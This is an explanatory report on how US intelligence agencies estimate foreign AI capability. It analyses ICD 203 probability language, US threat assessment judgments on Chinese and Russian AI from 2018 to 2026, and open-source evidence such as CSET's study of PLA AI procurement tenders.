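# How intelligence agencies and defense net assessment offices estimate foreign AI capability

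## What an intelligence estimate is, and what it means to estimate AI capability

An estimate of foreign AI capability is a government's judgment of how good another state is at artificial intelligence and what that state can do with it in war, espionage and cyber operations. Intelligence agencies write most of these estimates. Defense ministries also write some, usually to compare a rival with their own forces. The United States has by far the largest public record of such estimates. The US intelligence community (IC), which includes the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), has commented publicly on foreign AI since about 2018, mostly on China's. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the agencies' joint judgments and sets the rules for writing them.

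Agencies have to estimate foreign AI capability because they can seldom observe it directly. A foreign laboratory may keep its best model private, armies rarely publish how well their software works, and a government may not yet have decided how to use either. Analysts infer the rest from what they can observe, and state how confident they are.

### Estimate, threat assessment, net assessment, warning

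An intelligence estimate is a reasoned judgment about something not directly known, stated with a probability and a level of confidence. In his essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office for much of the early Cold War, distinguished things that are knowable but imperfectly known from things nobody can know yet. His example was a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Moscow might already have made a decision that the Americans could not see, or it might not yet have decided. Kent thought the analysts should give readers a likelihood in either case. AI involves both kinds of unknown. People at a Chinese company know how well its unreleased model performs, but perhaps nobody has decided how much the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, will let AI decide in 2035.

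The most formal American product of this sort is the National Intelligence Estimate, which presents the view of the whole intelligence community. The *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025), proposed by two members of the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025, would require the Director of National Intelligence to write one on Chinese AI systems within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The estimate would have to judge whether commercial Chinese systems have built-in bias, what data and designs they are based on, how Beijing might use them for influence operations or surveillance, and what risks follow from their spread. It would also have to recommend how the agencies and U.S. allies should monitor and counter harmful uses. The bill's list of questions does not include how well the Chinese systems perform against American ones.

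A public threat assessment is a regular survey of dangers, written for a legislature and the public. The main American one is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) last published in March 2026, as the law requires. It mainly covers threats over the next year, including fentanyl, terrorism and missiles, and has little more than a page on AI. The agencies keep further detail for classified briefings.

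Net assessment compares one's own side with a rival and examines how their strengths and weaknesses would play out against each other, usually over years. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment developed the method for the contest with the Soviet Union. According to *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, the office's job was to tell the defense secretary where the competition stood, which way it was moving, and where the United States was ahead or behind. In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, the White House asked the Defense Department and ODNI to keep updating their comparisons of how far American, competitor and adversary security establishments have adopted AI tools. It called these "AI net assessments", though comparing adoption is only part of the older method. It is hard to tell from outside whether the agencies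 have done the work. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit dated August 2026, lists 33 of the plan's 103 recommendations as having no publicly verifiable status, and its published text does not mention the net assessments.

Warning means telling decision-makers about a development early enough for them to act. An accurate report on a rival's new hacking system fails as a warning if it arrives after the break-ins. The Action Plan also includes something close to a warning task. It tells several agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects ("frontier" meaning among the most capable at a given date) that could affect national security.

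Officials use these labels loosely. The House bill has "threat assessment" in its title but requires an estimate, and the Yugoslavia estimate was plainly also meant as a warning.

### Directive 203: how likely, and how sure

ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets common rules for American intelligence analysts. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it in January 2015, and ODNI has amended it since. Analysts who state a likelihood must use a term from one of two sets, and each term stands for a range of percentages.

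| Probability | One set of terms | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable, probably |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The scale has no entry for zero or for certainty, and its bands vary in width. "Likely" covers 25 percentage points, while "almost certain" covers four. Readers can use the table to convert published judgments into probability ranges. For example, in March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that Chinese officials "probably fear" that a planned American missile shield would make Washington more willing to use force in a crisis. By the directive's scale, the agencies saw a 55 to 80 percent chance that the officials have this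 fear.

Without a fixed scale, readers assign their own numbers to estimative phrases. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, an early CIA survey, asked respondents what percentage each of 41 phrases signified. Policy offices consistently chose lower figures than intelligence analysts did, so policymakers read warnings as weaker than analysts meant them. The survey also repeated some of the phrases inside sentences from real intelligence documents. Answers with and without context agreed well, so the gap did not come merely from showing the phrases in isolation. In 1976 DIA put percentages into two of its major product lines, according to a CIA-hosted history of the IC's struggle to express uncertainty. Directive 203 is a compromise between words and percentages, with words in the text and the numbers in a key.

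Confidence is different from probability. It describes how well supported a judgment is, which depends on the amount and quality of the source material, the soundness of the logic and the analyst's understanding of the subject. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an about even chance of landing heads. The analyst might also put the chance that an unseen Chinese model beats the best American one at about even, but only because there is almost no information to go on. One new report could change the estimate about the model a lot, but it wouldn't change the one about the coin.

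Readers tend to combine "high confidence" and "likely" when the two appear together, so ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hypothetical analyst could comply by writing: "Country X will probably field the system by 2028. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one company's brochure." ODNI's directive does not define confidence levels as strictly as probability terms, so "low" and "high" are less precise than "likely".

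The demand that analysts explain their confidence came out of the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. That estimate was among those that used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty, and the 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to state their confidence and give the basis for it.

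The directive also requires analysts to distinguish between the information they have, the assumptions they make to fill gaps, and the judgments they reach. When an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong. A common assumption in estimates of AI capability is that a country's public models are its best. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec disputes this in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. He says China runs models that it does not release, so the real gap with the United States may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Anyone who ranks countries by public test scores is taking a position on this, even if they don't state it.

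It is unclear how closely analysts follow the probability scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the scale. The analyst wants to replace its seven bands with four broad ones because nobody can forecast human behavior to within five points. This is one person's recollection, and the complaint is somewhat exaggerated, since only the two end bands are that narrow and the words analysts do use by this account, "likely" and "unlikely", are already on the official scale. More seriously, the account suggests that analysts may write "likely" with no range in mind while readers look up the official one, 55 to 80 percent.

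Officials have also cited the standards as grounds for withdrawing finished work. The CIA (2026) announced in February that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 products retracted or substantively revised because they fell short of standards for tradecraft and political independence. Stabile, in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, examined one of them, on women in white supremacist violence, found its analysis strong and blamed the withdrawal on the administration's political agenda. In June ODNI rescinded two assessments of the unexplained illnesses called "Havana syndrome". ODNI said in a memo, KEYT reported, that the assessments had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an absence of evidence. Whether or not that criticism was fair, analysts can easily make the last of these mistakes when estimating AI capability, because not having seen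 a secret model is weak evidence that none exists if they had no good view of where it would be.

### Four layers of AI capability

Directive 203 governs how an analyst states a judgment about a rival's AI capability, but it does not define "AI capability." Officials and researchers use the phrase to mean at least four different things.

Inputs are the skilled people, advanced chips, money, data, and electricity that a country puts into AI. Model performance is how well the resulting systems do on testable tasks. Adoption is how much the armed forces and intelligence agencies use those systems in their daily work. Effect is the difference AI makes in operations, such as more targets found per hour or a break-in that would have failed without it.

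A country can lead on some of these measures and trail on others, as two invented countries show. Norland has three times as many advanced chips as Sudland and spends far more on research. Sudland's engineers use computing power more efficiently, and their best model beats Norland's on most tests. Norland's army has given AI tools to half its staff, who mostly use them to write reports, with no effect in the field. Sudland's generals distrust the technology and allow it in only one hacking unit, but that unit now finds flaws in foreign networks in hours instead of weeks. Norland is ahead on inputs and adoption, and Sudland is ahead on performance and effect, so either could defensibly be called the leader in AI. An analyst who inferred Norland's battlefield strength from its chip count would be moving from inputs to performance, then to adoption, then to effect, and each step would be an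 assumption in the directive's sense.

Published frameworks differ in what they measure. RAND's *Net Technical Assessment*, a method proposed to the Pentagon, covers first the technical state of the art, then how nations stand relative to one another, then what the technology could do for important military objectives. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) treat national AI power somewhat like an air force. They measure it by total computing power and by the number of frontier models a country has in the newest generation, in the last three generations and over all generations. They call these measures notional. The measures exclude adoption and effect, so a country could score well on all of them even if its armed forces hardly used AI.

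Recent American policy focuses heavily on adoption. In the Action Plan, the White House named slow uptake in large organizations, rather than a shortage of models, as the main bottleneck to benefiting from AI. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, summarized by the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The Cipher Brief goes further and calls a small lead in models effectively meaningless in military terms, since armed forces take years to absorb the technology. That argument is persuasive for forces that must retrain people and refit equipment, but less so for a hacking team, which may be able to run a new model on the computers it already has.

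AI capability is harder to estimate than a weapon that analysts can count. The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment gave a figure for missiles that threaten the American homeland, more than 3,000 now and more than 16,000 by 2035. For AI it ranked China as the most capable competitor and listed China's advantages, such as talent, data and government funding. Unlike a missile, a model is a file that can be copied, so a state that steals one, or downloads one its developer has published, gets the whole model while the first owner keeps it. What a model can do also depends on who is using it. Better instructions, added software tools or more computing time can draw out abilities that an earlier test missed, so a test result is closer to a minimum than a maximum. The models to be assessed also keep changing. The Wilson Center reports that by August 2026 the US government's AI testing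 center had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary joint assessment with Britain of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The evidence behind the 2026 threat assessment stops at 14 March, so by December its ranking is almost nine months old.

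## What US threat assessments have said about foreign AI since 2018

In 2018 the US intelligence agencies wrote about the problems AI would cause in general. By 2025 they described China as a rival for AI leadership and assessed how its military planned to use large language models. In 2026 they gave AI its own section in a chapter on technology and ranked China above every other competitor, but they published fewer details about foreign AI than the year before. They published no estimate in either 2025 or 2026 of how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

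### 2018 to 2024: general concerns

*Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Coats, 2018) discussed AI in a short section on emerging technology, alongside biotechnology, new materials and 3D printing. Daniel Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, submitted the assessment to the Senate as his written statement. He wrote that the spread of AI was "likely to prompt new national security concerns". His examples were satellite image analysis and cyber defense, two labor-intensive jobs that machine learning could largely automate. He also expected AI to affect employment and privacy. He named no country there.

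On the official scale, "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance. By that definition, Coats left at least a 20 percent chance that the spread of AI would raise no new security concerns. He can hardly have meant that. He seems to have used the word in its everyday sense, so converting it into a percentage isn't informative.

In January 2019 the agencies came closer to comparing countries. NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2019) reproduces their judgment that a "global race" in AI would probably speed up the development of highly capable, "application-specific" systems that matter for national security. That sentence does not name the competitors. The same month, Coats told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2019) that adversaries were investing heavily in AI, communications technology, biotechnology and materials science. That is a judgment about inputs, but he gave no amounts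 and did not say which adversaries were investing in which fields.

The phrase "application-specific" in the 2019 judgment fits a system that recognizes faces or finds tanks in photographs. It fits poorly with the language models the agencies were writing about six years later, which one developer can train and many users can apply to very different jobs. The judgment isn't exactly wrong, since specialized systems did improve. But the agencies had set no date or threshold, so almost any course AI took would have been consistent with it, including one they didn't foresee.

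In 2024 the agencies wrote more about misuse by governments. The trade publication CDO Magazine (2024) quoted their warning that AI and biotechnology were spreading so fast that it was hard for companies and governments to shape norms on privacy, civil liberties and ethics. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies also raised the possibility of new chemical weapons, and of new materials that could make the Chinese or Russian military more competitive. They thought governments "likely" to use intrusive new technologies, including generative AI, for transnational repression (pursuing critics who live abroad) over the next several years. This judgment is easier to check than those of 2018 and 2019 because it includes an actor, a purpose and a rough date. But it isn't limited to generative AI, so it would also prove correct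 if a government harassed exiles with ordinary spyware.

### The judgments by layer

The four layers of AI capability (inputs, model performance, adoption and effect) help to sort these statements and the later ones. Some judgments fit none of the layers because they concern a state's intentions. The table lists the main judgments from the assessments of 2018, 2019, 2024, 2025 and 2026. Its last two rows come from *Statement by Director, Defense Intelligence Agency*, in which the director, Adams, gave a House subcommittee his own survey of foreign threats in 2026.

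| Year | Judgment | Layer | Probability word | Measure | Could events prove it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The spread of AI will raise new security concerns | Effect, loosely | likely | None | Hardly |
| 2019 | A global race will speed up the development of capable, specialized AI | Performance | likely | None | Hardly |
| 2024 | Governments will use generative AI and other tools against critics abroad | Adoption | likely | None | Only if no government did |
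| 2025 | China has a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 | Intention | almost certainly | None | Only if no such strategy exists |
| 2025 | The PLA plans to use language models for deception and attack | Intention | probably | None | Hardly |
| 2025 | Chinese firms lead the world in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance | Performance | None | None | Yes, with comparative tests |
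| 2025 | China will have trouble making good 7-nanometer chips in volume without better tools | Inputs | None | Chip generation | Yes |
| 2025 | Russian chipmakers have mastered nothing finer than 65 nanometers | Inputs | None | Chip generation | Yes |
| 2025 | Russia's military use of AI will sharpen its tactics for a future war | Effect | probably | None | Only in such a war |
| 2026 | China is the most capable competitor in AI | Unclear | None | Rank only | Only if another competitor passed it |
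| 2026 | China is driving AI adoption at scale | Adoption | None | None | Hardly, without a threshold |
| 2026 | China will speed up efforts to depend less on the United States for chips and AI | Inputs | likely | None | Loosely |
| 2026, Adams | AI will be the most influential technology for future warfare | Effect | almost certainly | None | Not for many years |
| 2026, Adams | Russia has used drones with limited AI in Ukraine since 2023 | Adoption | None | Start date | Yes |

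The agencies mostly use probability words in judgments that events could hardly refute. They use none in the statements that someone could check, such as those on chips and on Russian drones. Part of this has an innocent explanation, since analysts use probability words for inferences and omit them when they think they are reporting facts. What Russian factories can make may count as a fact. The statement about Chinese 7-nanometer chips is harder to explain this way because it is a forecast, yet the agencies wrote simply that China "will face challenges".

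Chips are also the only subject for which the assessments give concrete measures. Manufacturers label each generation of chips in nanometers, and a smaller number means a more advanced chip. In 2025 the U.S. Intelligence Community said China had made 7-nanometer chips for phones and cryptocurrency mining with older deep ultraviolet equipment. It said Chinese researchers were also exploring ways to reach 3 nanometers on the same machines. The agencies expected China to have trouble with quality and volume unless it got newer extreme ultraviolet tools. They put Russia at 65 nanometers and said it aimed to mass-produce 28-nanometer chips by 2030.

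The most precise figure in the passage is China's 39.3 percent share of world capacity for older logic chips, those of 28 nanometers and up. These chips go into cars, home appliances and many military systems, so the figure matters for trade and weapons production, but it has little bearing on how good Chinese language models are. Even the 7-nanometer judgment is about an input, so readers have to guess how much Chinese models would improve with better chips.

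### 2025: two judgments about intentions

The best-known AI judgment in the 2025 assessment is that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. "Almost certainly" means a probability of 95 to 99 percent, which here applies to whether China has a strategy with that 2030 goal. The agencies gave no odds on whether China would overtake the United States.

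The agencies judged that China has a strategy to lead in AI by 2030, and that judgment could be right whichever country leads that year. Only evidence that China had no such strategy, or had one with a different aim, would prove them wrong. The agencies used the strongest term on their scale for this judgment, but it was already one of the better documented facts about Chinese AI. Contrary evidence was never very likely, because China's government had announced a 2030 target for AI leadership in a public plan in 2017.

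A country could be the "most influential" in AI without having the most capable model, by selling surveillance systems, giving its models away or writing the international rules. The agencies may have chosen the word for this reason, since the same paragraph mentions China's campaign for its own vision of AI governance. A year later they wrote, without a probability word, that China aims to become the "global AI leader" by 2030. They did not explain whether the change came from new evidence or ordinary editing.

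The agencies' other judgment with a probability word is that the PLA "probably plans" to use large language models to deceive opponents, create fake news, imitate personas and "enable attack networks". The last phrase could refer either to attacks on computer networks or to networks that carry out attacks.

The probability again applies to a plan. An army may plan to use language models for deception without having a good enough model, getting permission to use it, or fooling anyone. Someone with access to Chinese military planning could settle whether the plan exists, but outsiders would have a hard time. A Chinese deception campaign that used a language model would support the judgment, but the absence of one would not disprove it, because the PLA might have dropped the plan, delayed it or hidden the results.

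Judgments about intentions can be easier to test than this. In 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community assessed that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. An invasion that year would be strong evidence against the judgment, though not proof, because leaders can change their minds. A comparable judgment on AI might be that the PLA does not plan to let models choose targets without human approval before 2030.

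In its 2025 threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community said that Chinese firms already led the world in mass surveillance, video analytics, and voice and image recognition. This was its one bold claim about how good Chinese AI is. The agencies gave no measure, but an outsider could test at least the recognition systems against foreign ones. These are mostly the specialized kind of AI that the agencies had in mind in 2019. They also reported a boom in generative AI and a large number of Chinese models, but did not say whether any of the models were good. The assessment does not mention DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had caused a worldwide stir two months earlier.

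In 2025, the agencies also called Russia's AI applications "nascent" and reported that Russia had used AI-enabled antidrone equipment in Ukraine. They judged that Russia's military use of AI would "probably" improve its tactics in any future conflict with the United States or NATO. This is one of the few public judgments about the effect of AI on military performance, but it could be tested only in such a conflict. The sections on Iran and North Korea do not mention AI.

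### 2026: "the most capable competitor"

In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space". The agencies wrote in the same paragraph that the United States leads in AI innovation, which puts China second. The sentence about China has no probability word and no measure of how far behind China is.

The assessments omit how far China trails the United States, which matters more for most decisions than China's rank among competitors. China would be the most capable competitor if its best model trailed the best American one by a month and every other country trailed by at least a year. It would also be the most capable competitor if it trailed by three years and everyone else by four. An official deciding on export controls or on the security of American laboratories would probably choose differently in the two cases.

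It is also unclear what China is most capable at. In the next sentence, the agencies wrote that China is driving AI adoption "at scale" at home and abroad. They credited this to its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, which are mostly inputs. They did not mention the performance of any Chinese model. The ranking could therefore rest on any of these things, or on a general impression of all of them.

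The agencies do publish numbers for things they can't observe well. In the same assessment, they wrote that al-Qa'ida "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members. They could have given a similarly wide range for China's lag in AI. But a lag is harder to define than membership, because it depends on which tests the analyst picks and which models count, and a single published figure might have looked more solid than it was. That is a fair reason to leave out the number, but it doesn't explain why the agencies also left out the layer.

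The agencies also discussed AI outside the technology chapter of the 2026 assessment. In the section on Asia, they wrote that China will likely keep the United States dependent on it for goods such as critical minerals and drones, while speeding up efforts to reduce its own dependence on the United States in semiconductors and AI. This is the assessment's only judgment on Chinese AI that includes a probability word. In the military section, they expected uncrewed systems to make real-time surveillance and targeting available to many militaries, particularly when combined with commercial satellite images and AI.

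The cyber section covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups without mentioning AI, although the agencies wrote in the AI section that the technology could influence both attack and defense in cyberspace. They also didn't mention AI when they listed disinformation among Russia's tools. They reported that AI had already influenced targeting in "recent conflicts", which would be a judgment about effect, but they named neither the conflicts nor the side that used AI, so the statement may not be about foreign AI.

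Defense One judged that the agencies treated AI far more prominently in 2026 than in the two years before. That is true of where they placed AI and of how they covered AI in general, but they wrote more about foreign AI in 2025. By 2026 the agencies had dropped the PLA's plans for language models, the Chinese lead in recognition and surveillance, Russia's antidrone equipment and all the nanometer figures.

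The agencies did not explain the change, but the layout may be part of the reason. In 2025 they arranged the document by actor, so the paragraph on AI in the China section was about China. In 2026 they arranged it mainly by type of threat, as Wang (2026) described in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* for the legal site Lawfare. AI shared a chapter with quantum computing, and most of the text on AI is about what the technology can do regardless of who uses it. The agencies also warned in the foreword against thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States, and they may have cut some material for that reason.

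### What the Defense Intelligence Agency adds

Lt. Gen. James Adams wrote his statement after late March 2026, so he had slightly newer information, and he wrote it for a subcommittee that deals with military intelligence. His boldest judgment is that AI "almost certainly will be the most influential technology for future warfare" over the next 20 years, because it could improve every aspect of military power, from command and electronic warfare to drone swarms, logistics and equipment design. It will be a long time before anyone can check this judgment. Even then, people will argue about whether AI mattered more than, for instance, cheap drones, because he named no measure of influence.

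Adams was more useful on particular uses of AI. He wrote that Russia has flown drones in Ukraine since 2023 with limited AI functions for navigation and target detection. He thus dated Russia's adoption and, by calling the functions "limited", made a modest claim about their quality. He added that the war had slowed Russian research on some emerging technologies while giving Russia a place to explore AI for military systems. He also expected militaries to adopt recent commercial advances in robotics, "probably" within ten years. He wrote that North Korean hackers were using AI to automate phishing and create fake resumes. The March assessment had described North Koreans using false credentials to get jobs abroad, but had not mentioned AI in that context.

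He also described two ways a state can gain capability without building a good model itself. An analyst who looked only at the state's own laboratories would miss both. Several open-source AI tools for computational biology have become available worldwide since 2024, and Adams wrote that they improve what adversaries can do in chemistry and biology. He also wrote that the spread of "Safe City" surveillance systems and facial recognition will make it easier for adversaries to track Americans overseas.

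Adams wrote that the United States and its allies keep an advantage in chip design and manufacturing, and that export controls are slowing China down. He said China has still narrowed the gap by using less efficient techniques on older equipment and by exploiting policy loopholes. He wrote that Russia "significantly lags" the leaders. He gave no figures for any of this, not even the nanometer labels that the agencies had published a year earlier.

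He was willing to put a date on an uncertain technology when he wrote that a quantum computer able to break encryption was "probably still at least a decade away". That judgment has a threshold, a date and a probability word, and a working machine in 2030 would count against it. He wrote nothing comparable about AI. AI may have no single threshold as obvious as breaking encryption, but an agency could choose one, such as when a rival's drones can first find and attack targets without a human operator.

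### Criticisms of the 2026 assessment

Defense One objected most to the disappearance of AI disinformation from the 2026 assessment and from the Senate hearing held the day it was released. At the 2024 hearing, by contrast, Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia was using AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine. William Burns, then head of the CIA, said that threat actors in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone attackers. Brett Holmgren, a State Department intelligence official, said that generative AI would make it easier for actors with few resources to interfere in elections.

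The U.S. Intelligence Community was still reporting on AI in foreign influence operations in 2025. It said pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in 2024 to stir up arguments over drug use, immigration and abortion. It expected China to use covert influence more regularly as it fielded AI to improve its methods and avoid detection. It also said Russia made deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, to spread misinformation, influence people and stoke fear. Defense One was therefore a little unfair in writing that the agencies had noted the deepfakes in 2025 without describing their intent.

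Defense One linked the omission to politics, noting that the Trump administration and the Republican Party had dismantled efforts against misinformation, including an office at the State Department. The timing fits that explanation, but the article gives no evidence that anyone ordered the passage removed, and the change of layout could explain part of the omission. Adams still wrote in his official statement that state and nonstate actors had used generative AI for influence operations, though only in half a sentence and without naming a country.

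Montgomery and Yang (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that the agencies hedged on the most pressing threats, including specific cyber operations that adversaries were already running. They praised the agencies for treating AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers" for adversaries and as a problem for the defense of critical infrastructure. The praise seems generous on AI. The agencies listed things in the AI section that the technology could do for any military, but they tied none of them to a named adversary's operations and did not discuss infrastructure.

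The hearing supports the complaint about cyber operations. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators about an August 2025 data-extortion operation in which the perpetrators used an AI tool against governments, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. The written cyber section included no such case, although the agencies could evidently discuss one in public.

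The standard reply to all of this is that a public summary has to protect sources and that policymakers can get the rest in secret. The agencies offered Congress more information "in a classified setting" in both 2025 and 2026, and Adams noted that further details exist at higher classifications. The reply is strong for the performance of secret models. If the agencies announced that an unreleased Chinese model matched the best American one, Chinese security officials would start looking for the source.

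Secrecy is a much weaker explanation on disinformation, because propaganda videos are public by design and the agencies had discussed them openly for two years. It doesn't explain the vague ranking of China either, since the agencies could have said whether they meant its models, its chips or its use of AI without exposing anyone. Adams called his open statement "a critical service" for Congress, the American public and allies, but many of those readers can't see the classified version and have only the published sentence.

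## Open, commercial and secret sources of evidence

The intelligence agencies rarely disclose the evidence behind their judgments on Chinese AI. Researchers outside government usually disclose theirs, so their work is the best public source on how to study a rival's AI from a distance.

Open-source intelligence comes from material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as research papers, patents and government tenders. Agencies also buy commercially available information, such as company records, satellite images and threat reports. Secret collection uses human sources, who pass on information covertly, and technical methods such as intercepting messages. The same fact can come from more than one type of source. For example, a Chinese company's registration may be public in China and reach an American analyst through a paid database.

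Large inquiries mix these sources. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese AI models. They drew on public research, documents obtained from companies such as Airbnb, and classified briefings. Their report has a classified annex.

### What each source can and cannot show

| Source | What analysts can learn from it | What it leaves open |
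|---|---|---|
| Research papers and patents | Which problems researchers work on, and how | Whether anyone uses the results |
| Job and talent records | Where skilled people trained and who wants to hire them | How good their unpublished work is |
| Policy texts | What leaders want, and the official line | Whether officers and companies follow it |
| Military tenders | What a unit asked for, and sometimes the price and the winner | Whether the product arrived, worked and went into use |
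| Company registers | A firm's age, address, capital and registered owners | Who really controls it |
| Satellite images and power data | The size and growth of a data center | Which chips are inside and what they are running |
| Chip trade records | Declared shipments | Smuggled chips and rented computing time |
| Human sources | Plans, private test results, disagreements | Whether the source is honest and well placed |
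| Intercepts | What the people involved tell each other | What they never discuss, or discuss only in person |

Papers are most useful as evidence about methods. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that military researchers had trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. This technique, called distillation, can produce a small, specialized model that runs on local machines. The papers are good evidence that the researchers knew and used the technique, but poor evidence that any military unit received the resulting models. Patents are even weaker evidence of that, since an inventor can patent something that nobody builds.

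Counting papers and patents is easier than reading them, but the totals are an even weaker guide to capability. A simple count gives a minor variation on an old method the same weight as a breakthrough. Weighting papers by citations reduces this problem but still misses work that a laboratory never published. Patent totals also rise when governments or universities reward people for filing. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, published expert suggestions for linking papers to patents, which could help analysts follow an idea from a laboratory toward a product.

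Talent records have a similar limit because they measure only an input. In another study, CSET researchers examined 550 winners of major science and technology prizes from 2014 to 2024 and found that immigrants made up nearly half of the American winners. Most of those immigrants had first come as students, postdoctoral researchers or visiting scholars. An analyst could trace Chinese AI engineers in the same way to learn where they trained and which employers attract them. But two laboratories with equally impressive staff can produce very different models, particularly if one has more chips.

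Policy texts are good evidence of what leaders want others to believe or do. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) describes a long-standing promise in the Chinese military's newspaper that the military may no longer be able to keep. An analyst who read only the newspaper might conclude that the PLA has little interest in machine-aided command, but its purchasing documents suggest otherwise. The two sources don't strictly contradict each other, because software can advise a commander without replacing one. Official denials need the same care. CSET translated a Chinese government press release rejecting American accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models. The release shows Beijing's position but provides hardly any evidence about what the companies did.

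Satellite images and power data are attractive for estimating computing power because they don't depend on anyone's honesty. If a data center appears to draw 100 megawatts, and each AI chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the site could run about 67,000 chips. It could also run half as many chips that each need twice the power, and neither figure shows whether the owner is training a frontier model or serving videos.

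Trade records give an incomplete picture of who has which chips, because not every chip is accurately declared at customs. Pearson (2026), in *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*, reported the Select Committee's finding that China uses "sophisticated smuggling networks" to get restricted chips. Buyers can also rent computing time. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a July 2024 request from a PLA unit for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. A customs record might show where such chips first went, but not whether the army later rented time on them.

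### CSET's study of PLA tenders

Tenders are more direct evidence about the armed forces than papers or trade records, because military units write them to get something they want. CSET has published the most detailed public work on them. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) compiles 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. The PLA was the buyer in most of them, and state-owned defense companies were the buyers in the rest. Most of the notices announced the winner of a competition, while the others announced purchases from a single chosen supplier.

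To find AI contracts, the researchers searched procurement documents for a long list of Chinese keywords, from "neural network" to "swarm". They applied a longer list to the project titles to separate AI contracts from others. They also gave each notice to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with their definition of an AI-related contract. They accepted the result if the keywords and the model agreed; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided. The researchers used the same model to extract each contract's title, value, winner and bidders, and checked a subset by hand.

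Their broad definition excludes medical systems but includes any contract that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that may run them, or the collection, processing or labeling of data. The title keywords include "analysis", "simulation", "cloud platform" and "Beidou", the name of China's satellite navigation system. The check with the model should remove some ordinary software, but a plain data-processing job can still meet the definition. The researchers also had no classified documents, and they wrote that their data almost certainly understate what the Chinese defense sector buys. So the dataset probably includes some contracts that involve little AI and omits some that involve a lot.

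The number of PLA AI tenders an analyst finds depends heavily on the search. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the data vendor Datenna, draws on more than 850,000 PLA procurement records that the company has collected since 2020. Datenna flagged 1,617 tenders using two keywords, roughly "smart" and "intelligent". CSET found far more in two years of award notices alone. Both counts are valid, but they come from different searches and should not be combined to show a trend.

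#### Who won the contracts

The CSET data list 3,789 organizations as bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 439 that won at least two. They credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent organization, which reduced the 439 to 338, and sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors".

The nontraditional vendors make up 243 of the 338 and won the most contracts, 764, against 423 for research institutions. State-owned enterprises won the most money, $242.9 million against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors. Their average contract was worth $747,340, more than four times the average in either of the other groups. The largest state-owned winner, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts. An analyst could use these figures to argue either that start-ups are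 transforming Chinese defense, by counting contracts, or that state-owned enterprises still dominate it, by counting money.

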